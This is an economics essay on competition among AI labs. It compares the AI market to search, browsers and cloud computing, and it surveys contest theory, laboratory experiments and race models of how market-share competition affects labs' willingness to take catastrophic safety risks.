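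AI costs money each time someone uses it. Microsoft could give away another copy of a browser for almost nothing, but a free chatbot gets more expensive to run as it becomes more popular, so Google can't copy Microsoft's strategy as cheaply. Chan and colleagues think the cost still favors Google, which designs its own chips, runs its own cloud and has profits from search to spend. If the computing for a task costs $1 to supply and a cloud company charges a lab $1.40 for it, the lab loses money by charging its customers $1.20, while Google can charge the same price and make a profit.

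People can also benefit from using several AI products because the products are good at different things, whereas browsers all did much the same job and most people used one. This difference makes a single winner less likely, but it is smaller among consumers than Chan and colleagues suggest. They rely on a looser estimate that one in five AI users had several apps. A stricter count puts the share at 14 percent, which would make chatbot users a good deal like browser users. The difference is much clearer among businesses.

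AI improves continuously, whereas new versions of browsers came out about once a year. Researchers also hold much of the knowledge and can leave to start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Chan and colleagues expect market positions to change faster as a result. This is a good reason to doubt that technical leads will last. Even a better model may not be enough to protect a lab, since Netscape lost its customers to a slightly worse product.

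Microsoft lost its lead in browsers to Google. Chrome, launched in 2008, had overtaken Internet Explorer by about 2012, even though Internet Explorer still came with every Windows computer. Chrome was faster and worked better with modern websites. A default product can apparently beat a slightly better one for years and still lose to a much better one from a company that can afford to promote it.

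### Why cloud companies kept their profits

Cloud companies rent out computing power, storage and tools such as databases. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29 percent of worldwide cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. No single firm dominates, but competition hasn't led to the thin profits of Bertrand competition. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $39.8 billion on revenue of $107.6 billion in 2024, a margin of 37 percent.

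Britain's Competition and Markets Authority finished an investigation of cloud computing in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of British cloud spending and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched providers each year. It attributed the low switching rate to technical differences between clouds, which force customers to rebuild their systems when they move, and to egress fees for moving data out of a cloud. It also objected that Microsoft charged more for some of its software when customers ran it on a rival's cloud.

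Egress fees can discourage a company from using two clouds even more than from leaving one. Suppose a company stores 500 terabytes of data in one cloud and the fee is 5 cents per gigabyte. Moving everything out once costs $25,000. Keeping the data there and sending 100 terabytes a month to another cloud for analysis costs $60,000 a year.

The three largest cloud providers began waiving fees for departing customers in 2024, which lowers the first cost but not the second. From January 2027, European Union law will ban providers from charging customers to switch. Providers may still charge customers who use two clouds at once, but only at cost.

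Narayanan and Kapur studied six industries that needed huge infrastructure investments, including railroads, electricity and airlines, and found that the companies that built the infrastructure usually earned little from it. Cloud computing was one of two partial exceptions. They attribute its profits to exit fees, contracts that commit customers to spending a certain amount, and managed services, which are hard-to-replace tools that the cloud company runs for its customers. The British authority did not find that the spending commitments harmed competition, so managed services and technical differences probably matter more.

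The other exception was TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. It kept its profits by getting so far ahead in manufacturing that it had almost no competition, which no AI lab has managed.

Narayanan and Kapur also list three things that make ordinary business software profitable: an extra copy costs nothing to make, customers find it hard to leave, and the product stays useful for many years. Selling a model's output through an API currently has none of these advantages. Every token costs money to produce, customers can change models fairly easily, and a model goes out of date within months.

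Exit fees give API providers little protection because text takes up so little space. A million tokens is about four megabytes, which would cost about a fiftieth of a cent to transfer at the rate above. Models also differ much less technically than clouds do. A company that moves its database to another cloud may have to rewrite large parts of its software, but switching models rarely requires this.

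The cloud companies' hold on their customers doesn't necessarily help the labs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell models from several developers, so a company can stay with Amazon's cloud for ten years and change its AI model every few months, which leaves the labs still competing for its work.

### Which comparison fits which AI product?

Chatbots are most like search engines. People use them out of habit, rarely compare them and often don't know how good the alternatives are. However, Google has both the leading search engine and the defaults that protect it, while OpenAI has only the leading chatbot. Google, Apple and Microsoft control the defaults on phones and computers, so defaults are more likely to help ChatGPT's rivals than to protect its lead. The browser contest is a useful warning for OpenAI, which depends on its AI products for income as Netscape depended on its browser.

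A newcomer can't attract most chatbot users with a lower price, because they already pay nothing. Asoni and colleagues argue that newcomers could not undercut Google's search engine because it was free, while AI companies charge for their products and so leave room for cheaper rivals. That opening exists only among business customers and subscribers.

APIs are most like cloud computing, since a few large suppliers sell to businesses that can compare them. The cloud market shows that such suppliers can survive for many years. But cloud profits are a poor guide to what labs can earn from APIs, because customers can replace a model much more easily than a cloud provider. Agents that store a company's records and run its daily work would be more like the cloud in this respect, and their makers could earn similar profits.

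| Industry | Mechanism | Result | Does it apply to chatbots? | Does it apply to APIs and agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Defaults, inattention and unfamiliar rivals | One firm with about 90% of searches | Yes, but rivals own most defaults | Little, because businesses test alternatives |
| Search | Learning from clicks | Small measured effect on market share | Little sign so far | Possibly, for agents |
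| Personal computers | Programs written for the most popular system | One firm with at least 95% of the market | Little, because connectors are shared | Only if tools work with a single lab's agents |
| Phones | App makers can afford to serve both systems | Two large systems | Yes, connector makers serve several labs | Yes, one program can call several models |
| Browsers | Free product bundled with a dominant one | A newcomer lost its lead to an established firm | Yes, though free use is expensive | Partly, through office software and clouds |
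| Cloud computing | Technical differences, managed services and exit fees | A few large, profitable suppliers | Little | Weakly for APIs, more strongly for agents |

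## How do incentives change when rewards are shared instead of won outright?

A patent race and a market like cloud computing look like very different kinds of competition, but economists can describe both with one formula. Gordon Tullock proposed it in 1980 for contests in which people spend money to win a prize, and it is the best-known contest success function:

p_i = e_i^r / (e_1^r + e_2^r + … + e_n^r)

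Here e_i is the effort of firm i, measured in money, n is the number of firms, and r is the decisiveness. The formula for dividing a market between products of different quality has the same form, but this one is based on the firms' spending.

In *The theory of contests*, Corchón treats the result, p_i, as firm i's chance of winning the whole prize, and adds that it can also be the fraction of the prize that the firm receives. Models of AI competition use both meanings. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) sets r to 1 and uses the formula for the chance of winning a contest that pays the winner 1 and everybody else nothing. The leading example in Fudenberg and Koh's model uses a similar formula to divide profits that both firms go on earning. In Loury's patent race, a firm's chance of being first is also its share of all the research effort, and *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024)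 describes his model and Tullock's as closely related.

### How much will each firm spend?

Suppose the reward is worth V. A firm keeps raising its spending as long as another dollar brings in more than a dollar. The extra dollar brings in

r × p_i × (1 − p_i) × V / e_i

If the n firms are equally good, each ends up with p_i = 1/n. Setting the expression equal to one dollar then gives the amount that each firm spends, which also limits how many leading labs a market can support:

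e = r(n − 1)V / n²

With a reward of 100 and two firms, this comes to 25 times r.

| Decisiveness r | Each firm spends | Each firm receives on average | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Each firm receives 50 on average in every row, because equal efforts cancel out. When leads are more decisive, the firms spend more to stay level. Total spending also rises with the number of rivals. If r is 1, two firms spend 50 in total, while ten firms spend 9 each, or 90 in total.

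With two firms, the formula stops working when r is above 2. At 4, for example, it has each firm spend 100 to receive 50 on average, so each would do better to spend nothing. But if one firm spends nothing, the other can win by spending almost nothing, so that can't last either. The firms have to vary their spending unpredictably. *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2015) showed that they choose among particular amounts that cluster near zero. Ewerhart attributes the gaps between these amounts to a cost of being "halfhearted", because a middling effort is expensive and still usually loses.

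### Why sharing alone doesn't soften rivalry

A firm that doesn't mind risk values a 40 percent share of a reward and a 40 percent chance of all of it equally, and it spends as much to pursue either one. Suppose A and B each spend 25 and r is 1. If A spends one more, its p_i rises from 50 percent to about 50.98 percent. This adds 0.98 to A's revenue in a market worth 100, or 0.98 to its average winnings in a race for a prize of 100. Either way, the gain is less than the extra 1, so A has no reason to spend it. Both contests therefore lead to the same spending and the same average profit.

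Firms can have a strong incentive to spend even in a market where several of them survive. If a firm's share depends on its effort, it loses customers with every dollar it holds back. The parameter r, which measures how strongly effort affects the outcome, can be high in a market as well as in a race, although people usually associate markets with a low r.

### How long a gain lasts

At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn a little over $100 billion a year. Suppose a lab could gain ten percentage points of a $100 billion market, worth $10 billion a year, by releasing a model early. The lab would earn an extra $2.5 billion if rivals won the customers back after three months, but $30 billion if it kept them for three years, so its incentive to release early is twelve times as large in the second case.

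In Tullock's formula, the longer a win lasts, the larger V, the value of the reward. Suppose two equal labs compete for an entire market worth $100 billion a year, and r is 1. If the win lasts three months, the reward is $25 billion and each lab spends $6.25 billion competing for it. If it lasts three years, the reward is $300 billion and each lab spends $75 billion.

However, customers who stay for years are also hard to win from a rival. Suppose every customer stays with a lab for ten years and the market has stopped growing, so only a tenth of customers choose a lab this year. A lab that wins ten extra percentage points of that group gains one point of the whole market for ten years, which is worth about the same as ten points for one year. Persistence therefore raises the stakes mainly when many customers are choosing for the first time, as they were in 2025, when most of the spending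 on model APIs was new.

### What the loser keeps

Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser still gets 40, however little it spent. Both firms are sure of 40, so they compete only for the other 60. With r equal to 1, each spends 15 instead of 25.

This kind of sharing softens rivalry. Income gives a firm a reason to work harder if it is proportional to the firm's effort, but not if the firm receives it regardless. A lab has some guaranteed income if its customers are too locked in to leave this year.

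Some laboratory evidence suggests that people put in less effort when rewards are shared. *Essays on experimental investigation of lottery contests* compared several ways of paying out prizes and found that people put in the most effort for a single grand prize, and less for equal prizes than for unequal ones.

A firm's incentive to compete depends on the gap between what it gets from winning and what it gets from losing, not on how rich it is. Google's search profits don't reduce its incentive to compete in chatbots if it earns them whether Gemini wins or loses. If losing the chatbot market would also mean losing some searches, Google has more at stake than the chatbot market alone.

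### Firms that care about risk

If a lab's owners dislike risk, a share of the market is worth more to them than an equal chance of winning all of it, and they may spend less on a contest they could lose completely. An owner with all their money in one lab might well prefer a guaranteed payoff of 30 to a 40 percent chance of 100. Investors with money in many companies can be more relaxed about risk, because a gain in one may offset a loss in another.

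Debt can reverse this preference. Suppose a lab has to pay 50 for computing power it has already ordered. If it is sure to earn 40, it goes bankrupt and its owners get nothing. If it instead has a 40 percent chance of earning 100 and otherwise earns nothing, its owners keep 50 when it succeeds, which is worth 20 on average. They prefer the gamble, although the lab's average income is 40 either way. A lab with large computing contracts could therefore behave as if it were in a race for one prize, even in a market that would support several firms.

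### What people do in laboratory contests

Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, tested whether people really treat a share and a chance alike. They recruited 144 students at Purdue University and drew new random pairs for every round. Each student received 100 units of play money per round and chose an effort between 0 and 100. Higher efforts were increasingly expensive, so an effort of 50 cost 25 and an effort of 100 cost 100. A computer multiplied the effort by a random number to get the student's performance, and a prize of 100 then went to the pair in one of three ways:

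- The better performer took it all.
- A lottery decided who took it all, with chances in proportion to performance.
- The two students shared it in proportion to performance.

Every student played 20 rounds of each contest. In half of the sessions the random number ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, which gave these results:

| Who gets the prize | Predicted effort | Average effort | Predicted profit | Average profit |
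|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better performer | 70.7 | 62.4 | 0 | 6.7 |
| The winner of a lottery | 34.6 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 19.7 |
| Both, in proportion | 34.6 | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |

The predictions assume that players care only about their average winnings. As predicted, people worked hardest when the better performer took everything, which is the most decisive contest. But effort differed between the lottery and the shared prize, where the theory predicted it would be the same.

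The difference is clearer in spending. Each pair always received 100, so a student's average spending was 50 minus the average profit. Students spent about 30 in the lottery and 23 when they shared the prize, a quarter less. In the other sessions, luck mattered more because the random number ranged from 0 to 2, and sharing reduced spending by only about an eighth. In both sets of sessions, replacing a sure win for the better performer with a lottery reduced spending more than replacing the lottery with a shared prize.

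To look for the reasons, Cason and colleagues also held a contest with a prize of zero, and almost 60 percent of the students still paid to try to win it. The keenest of these students put in about 9 points more effort than the others when there was a real prize. Students who disliked risk put in 5.7 points less effort in the lottery and 3.2 points less when they shared the prize. So sharing seems to weaken the effects of both the desire to win for its own sake and the fear of losing.

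The participants were students playing for about $25 each, and their results didn't carry over between rounds, so nobody could build a lasting market share. Some may also have drifted toward the middle of the scale, which would explain why so many averages are near 50. The experiment is better evidence that equal averages don't guarantee equal behavior than it is an estimate of how much less a lab would spend when competing for market share instead of a single prize.

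Sharing rewards can also attract more competitors. An earlier experiment, *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010), found that proportional prizes brought in more entrants and more total achievement than a winner-take-all tournament. Weaker contestants were more willing to take part, and stronger ones performed as well as they did in the tournament. A market that pays every lab in proportion to its work could therefore lead to more total effort than a race that most labs would refuse to enter.

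### How "enmity" sets the loser's reward

The most influential model of an AI race also depends on what the loser keeps. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described teams that compete by giving up safety instead of by spending money. The model works in five steps:

1. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
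3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets 0.
5. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 minus the "enmity".

Enmity measures how bad a team considers a rival's success, from 0, where it is as good as the team's own success, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster. It can come from ordinary business payoffs, without any hatred between teams. If the winner earns 100, each loser earns 40 and everyone earns nothing after a disaster, enmity is 0.6. In a race for one prize, losers earn nothing, so enmity is 1.

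Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times the enmity. But a team wins 1/n of the time, and when it does, the chance of disaster is now higher by x. The gain and the loss balance when

safety level = μ / (enmity × n)

or when the teams are completely safe, if the formula gives more than 1.

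If μ and enmity are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, they choose complete safety. With five teams, the same drop in enmity reduces the chance of disaster only from 80 to 60 percent.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a larger lead lets it be more careful. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its safety level to just under 0.3, for a 30 percent chance of a payoff of 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 percent chance of a payoff of 0.5. Both are worth 0.3 on average, so the second team has nothing to gain by overtaking. With an enmity of 1, the leader would have to cut its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead.

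These are the chances of disaster for two teams when μ is 1:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that, in their model, lower enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how much enmity exists between real labs.

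A model with low enmity still describes a race with one winner, not a fight for market share. The team with the highest score always wins, and a loser gets the same payoff whether it was a day or ten years behind. This payoff makes the teams more careful because they don't have to compete for it.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a pledge by firms to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner has to give away half, enmity is 1, and firms consider donating money only 20 percent as bad as losing it in a disaster. The pledge then reduces the effective enmity from 1 to 0.56, and two firms that know nothing about their capabilities choose a safety level of 0.9 instead of 0.5.

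*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries, with the winner's advantage set between 0 and 1. A smaller advantage makes it easier for both countries to pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds that sharing the prize with the second firm weakens the incentive to deploy first.

### A prize at the end and customers along the way

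Labs may be competing for customers today and for a much larger prize later. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) combines both in one model. Two firms have to complete W steps of development. At every step they share an income of b in proportion to their speed, and the first firm to finish also gets a prize of B. If they finish together, they split the prize.

A firm can be careful or careless. A careful firm has a speed of 1 and pays a safety cost at each step. A careless firm doesn't pay this cost and has a higher speed, 1.5 in most of the examples. At that speed, a careless firm competing with a careful one gets 60 percent of the income at each step, as in Tullock's formula with r equal to 1. But it may lose its income for a step if customers find out it is careless, and it risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

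The length of the race, W, determines whether the prize, B, or the income from customers per step, b, matters more. In the examples, B is 10,000 and b is 4. If the race has 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, and the income from customers hardly matters. If it has a million steps, the prize is worth 0.01 per step, and the firms are in effect competing for market share. The two are equal when B/W = b, at 2,500 steps.

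Han and colleagues assume that firms tend to copy whichever behavior has earned more. Careful behavior spreads more easily than careless behavior if the risk of a setback is high enough. Suppose being careful costs 1 per step and customers catch a careless firm 10 percent of the time. The payoffs then give these thresholds:

| Steps to the finish | Prize per step | Income from customers per step | Risk of a setback above which careful behavior spreads |
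|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4 | 77% |
| 2,500 | 4 | 4 | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 4 | 56% |

So if the risk is 60 percent, careless firms take over in the short race and careful ones in the long race, which matches the simulations.

In the short race, a careless firm that competes with a careful one earns about 152 per step if it avoids a setback, while two careful firms would earn 51 each. The careless firm earns about three times as much because it wins the whole prize and wins it sooner. In the longest race, carelessness only slightly more than doubles a firm's income, from 1 to about 2.2. Competing for customers makes cutting corners less attractive, but a firm still gains a lot from it if the risk of a setback is small.

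The change in incentives depends partly on how the firms compete. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) used the same payoffs but gave a few firms many more rivals than the rest, and careless development became less common in both short and long races.

In the model, a firm's income at each step depends only on its speed at that step. If careless firms could keep the customers they won, being careless for a short time would pay better than it does here.

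Growing sales make the model more like a market. If b rose from 4 to 40 and the prize stayed the same, the two would be equal at 250 steps instead of 2,500. But no lab knows how many steps are left, or whether there is a final prize. A lab that expects a decisive breakthrough within two years has reason to act as if it were in the short race. A rival that expects no such breakthrough for twenty years has reason to protect its income from customers, even if both labs sell to the same companies today.

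## Does competition for market share make firms more careful or more reckless?

Unlike the loser of a patent race, a lab that sells to customers every year has an income to protect, which should make it more careful. But a larger market share also brings in more income every year, and a lab can often win one by moving faster. In 2026, several economists used models to weigh these motives against a danger that all the labs share. In their models, competition for market share can be almost as dangerous as a race for one prize or much safer, depending mainly on how many customers a lead attracts and how much of their income the firms are fighting over.

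### How far will two rivals go?

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms whose ongoing profits grow with their own technology and shrink with their rival's. Both develop at the same fixed speed, and each chooses only when to stop. A firm that stops cannot restart, but it can still sell what it has developed.

Development itself creates the danger. Until both firms stop developing, a disaster could at any time end their profits forever, and the risk depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Economists call the rate of this risk a hazard. A hazard of 5 percent a year means that if no disaster has happened by the start of a year, there is roughly a 5 percent chance of one during that year.

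Suppose a firm is considering one more month of development while its rival stands still. Better technology would raise its profits by 1 percent from then on. A disaster would cost it all of those profits. If the chance of disaster that month is 0.5 percent, it should continue, and if the chance is 2 percent, it should stop. A firm therefore continues as long as

growth rate of its profit from its own progress > hazard rate

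The interest rate drops out, because it shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can immediately see whether the other has stopped, neither continues past the point where this comparison favors stopping for a firm that is level with its rival. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too.

To apply this to market share, suppose customers spend a fixed amount each year, and firm A's share is

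e^(κa) / (e^(κa) + e^(κb))

where a and b are the years of development that A and B have completed. This is a logit formula, in which shares depend on the size of a lead in time. The number κ measures decisiveness, because each year of lead multiplies the ratio of A's share to B's by e^κ.

A's share grows at the rate κ × (1 − A's share), because A can gain customers only from B. If the two firms have equal shares, that rate is κ/2, and they can keep going as long as it exceeds the hazard rate. If κ is 0.10 a year, they stop once the hazard reaches 5 percent a year. If κ is 0.90, they may continue until it reaches 45 percent.

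Firms may also stop sooner. If B stops first, A pulls ahead and has less of the market left to win. With κ at 0.90, A tolerates a hazard of 45 percent when it is level with B but only 18 percent once it has 80 percent of the market. Development always goes at least as far as one firm would take it if its rival stayed at the starting point.

The table shows both limits for a hazard that starts at 1 percent a year and doubles every year.

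| κ per year | Market split after a one-year lead | Highest hazard that level firms tolerate | When development ends | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 52.5 to 47.5 | 5% a year | After 2.2 to 2.3 years | 5 to 6% |
| 0.90 | 71 to 29 | 45% a year | After 2.8 to 5.5 years | 8 to 47% |

Neither case is a race for one prize, since a firm that is a year behind keeps 29 percent of the market even when κ is 0.90. The firms may still accept an almost 50 percent chance of losing everything.

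The market in this example has a fixed size, so better technology doesn't raise the two firms' combined earnings. Together they would do best if both stopped on the first day, and all of the danger comes from each trying to take the other's customers. If progress also raised a firm's sales by 10 percent a year, the two firms acting together would accept a hazard of up to 10 percent, while two evenly matched rivals would accept up to 10 percent plus κ/2. Market growth gives even a monopolist a reason to take risks, and competition for market share adds to it.

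### Seeing and trusting a rival

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh use their model to find out why such an agreement is hard to reach.

They first suppose that news of a stop arrives late. Until then, the firm that stopped loses customers to a rival that is still improving, and the danger keeps growing. If the news takes too long, each firm may do better to keep going, and disaster is then certain. In their worked example, with time counted in years, this happens only if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. The hazard in that example is extreme, with a 63 percent chance of disaster in a year, so both firms badly want the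 race to end.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic that will never stop, whatever the risk. In the same example, with news taking two years on average, the outcome depends on how confident each firm is that its rival is rational:

- If its confidence is below about 9 percent, neither firm ever stops.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, two rational firms might both stop at once or might race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
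- Above 17 percent, stopping first becomes worthwhile. At 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because the technology is so dangerous. If the annual chance of disaster is 45 percent instead of 63 percent, a firm must be about 38 percent confident before it will stop first. Firms therefore find it harder to cooperate when the danger is more moderate.

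Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can also make things worse. Suppose each firm is about 8 percent confident in its rival. If the news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, the two can still agree to stop on the same day. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to continue for a while and check that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails. Stopping becomes worthwhile again only if the news takes less than about seven months. A little more openness between distrustful labs could therefore prevent the only agreement that would have worked.

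### When can firms slow down together?

A firm in that model can only stop forever, while real labs can slow down and speed up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose any speed up to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety research and public institutions advance at their own steady speed. Both firms face a hazard only while the leading AI model is ahead of safety. Even if they pause, the hazard continues until safety catches up.

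Suppose that a year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 30 percent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 26 percent, and that safety advances half as fast as the firms can. They can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Three outcomes are possible, depending on the hazard they would face on average if they raced:

- Below 2 percent a year, they race. When both advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows by only 4 percent a year, and pacing gives up half of that. The danger is too small to justify the loss.
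- Between 2 and 15 percent, both racing and pacing can last. Each firm would prefer that both paced themselves, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race regardless.
- Above 15 percent, racing everywhere breaks down. A leader that slows to the speed of safety gives up half of its 30 percent growth, which is less than the danger it avoids, so it slows down even if its rival doesn't.

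The middle range is wider when more of a firm's gain comes at its rival's expense. In a mature market, where firms compete for the same customers, most of the gain does, so the lower limit falls toward zero while the upper limit stays the same. Firms fighting over market share therefore have a strong common interest in slowing down, but each has a strong reason not to go first.

Labs can also hide their progress by using a new model internally before releasing it. Suppose a firm agrees to pace itself but secretly races, and its rival finds out only when the new model is released. By then, the firm has a lead it can keep. If the firms discount future income at 8 percent a year and the hazard is 2.5 percent a year, pacing lasts only if the rival finds out within about seven and a half months. If the hazard is 4 percent, pacing lasts if the rival finds out within 2.4 years, because the lead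 is less valuable when disaster is more likely. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay.

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that the two firms know how large the danger is and agree about it. Real labs neither know nor agree, and a lab that thinks the hazard is 1 percent will race against a rival that thinks it is 10 percent. The models also count only the firms' own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to everyone else.

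### Where does the pressure to hurry come from?

Gan tries to measure how much each motive contributes. In the model, three labs race to build an AI that surpasses human scientists, and each decides how much of its computing power to spend on research. A slower lab reaches each new level of ability with more safety knowledge. At the end, every lab has a business worth something, and one also wins a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the businesses and the prize for all three.

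Each lab compares the danger that another month of delay would remove with the minimum reduction it requires before accepting the delay. Gan splits that minimum into three parts:

| Source of pressure | Why it makes a lab hurry | Size, percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Money that comes later is worth less | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | The lab ignores what its haste could cost its rivals | 0.50 |
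| Contest | Arriving earlier improves its chance of the prize | 7.5 |

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it. Suppose three labs are worth $600 billion each, and one lab's haste adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. That haste costs the three labs $18 billion on average, but the hasty lab counts only its own $6 billion and leaves out the harm to everyone else in the world.

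With N labs, the minimum reduction is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the discount rate, κ is the decisiveness per month and π is the prize as a fraction of everything the labs stand to gain together. Gan uses three labs, an r of 0.25 percent, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half, which gives about 8.3 percent a month. If all the labs had to follow the same rule on research, chosen to maximize their combined profits, only discounting would remain. They would accept another month of delay if it removed 0.25 percent or more.

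| Case | Months to the finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs, contest twice as decisive | 15 | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 | 75% |
| Three racing labs, contest half as decisive | 29 | 49% |
| Three labs, speed has no effect on who wins | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for all three labs | 69 | 6% |

In this model, the contest is much safer when a lead counts for less. Halving the decisiveness of a lead, with the prize unchanged, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 26 percentage points. Doubling it raises the share of computing power that labs use for research from 50 percent to the model's limit of 95 percent, but raises the chance of catastrophe by only 6 points.

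The contest and the hazard externality reinforce each other, so the share of the difference between racing and the common rule that each explains depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in the chance of catastrophe, while removing it second closes only 39 percent, an average of 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent, and the externality becomes the larger cause.

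These numbers describe a scenario, and Gan did not estimate them from data. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, then chooses the κ that produces this result. The contest has to be strong to explain such fast racing, so its large share of the pressure partly reflects this assumption. The fitted κ is 0.90 a year, the same as the higher value in the market-share example above, but that is not evidence that real customers are so sensitive to a lead.

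Gan leaves out income from customers, and adding it could change the result in either direction. A slower race would give the labs more years of sales, and serving customers would use chips that could otherwise go to research. But a lab in the lead would win more customers, which would be another reason to hurry. The net effect again depends on how strongly customers respond to a lead.

### Releasing too early or waiting for a rival

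In those models, the danger grows with the technology. Choi and colleagues instead study the decision to release a finished product. Two firms each have an AI model that may be unsafe. Each can release its model now, or test it for one period and then decide. Releasing a model shows whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one after one period.

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth $100 million a period. Each firm's model has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe model that serves the whole market costs its maker $1 billion in damages. Testing would find any problem. A firm that releases alone without testing loses $10 million on average in the first period, so the two firms together would do best to wait.

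Now suppose that the first firm to release keeps 60 percent of the market after its rival arrives, provided its model is safe. If both models are safe, which has an 81 percent chance, releasing early is worth an extra 10 points of share later, or $8.1 million on average. This is less than the $10 million loss, so a firm waits if its rival waits. But if the rival releases now, the two split the market and the damages, and the expected loss from joining in is only $5 million. That is less than the $8.1 million at stake, so the firm releases too. Both may release untested models only because each expects the other to do it. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

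If the first firm keeps 70 percent, the early release is worth $16.2 million, and both firms release without testing, whatever each expects the other to do. At 55 percent, both wait. The danger in this model arises because the early firm keeps its advantage after the rival has caught up. The danger is greater if the two labs' AI models tend to be safe or unsafe together, because a firm whose own model is safe is then more likely to face a safe rival later, so getting ahead of it is worth more.

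Competition can also make firms too slow. Suppose the two firms' models are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that they are unsafe is 15 percent, and testing finds only 70 percent of problems. Releasing one model would show whether both are safe. Together, the firms would earn $20 million on average if one released now, compared with $8.5 million if both waited and tested. But neither goes first, because the firm that did would lose $14 million on average while its rival learned the result without taking the risk.

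Labs probably learn from one another's releases in this way, but only about problems that somebody can notice and fix. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm. If a release caused a disaster that nobody could undo, the lesson would come too late, and the firm that waited would suffer along with the firm that released the product.

### Does it help to have fewer labs?

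Most of these models suggest that fewer competitors would be better, although antitrust authorities usually prefer more. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Speed raises a firm's chance of getting there first, and safety lowers the risk of disaster. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

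They also find that above a critical number of firms, the firms' expected payoff from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but they race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A disaster would hurt a firm just as much if it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win. Tan finds the same behavior in a model where only the winner gains much, and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region".

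The critical number of firms also determines whether giving each firm more resources, such as chips, raises or lowers the danger. More resources always make AGI arrive sooner. But according to UChicago Harris, they can also make a market with few firms safer, because each firm can then invest in both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in a concentrated market and reduce it in a crowded one.

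Gan gets a similar result for the number of labs. Two racing labs put 11 percent of their computing power into research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Three labs put in 50 percent and face a 75 percent chance. With four or five, the research share reaches its limit of 95 percent, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. The risk rises because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and ignores the losses of more labs.

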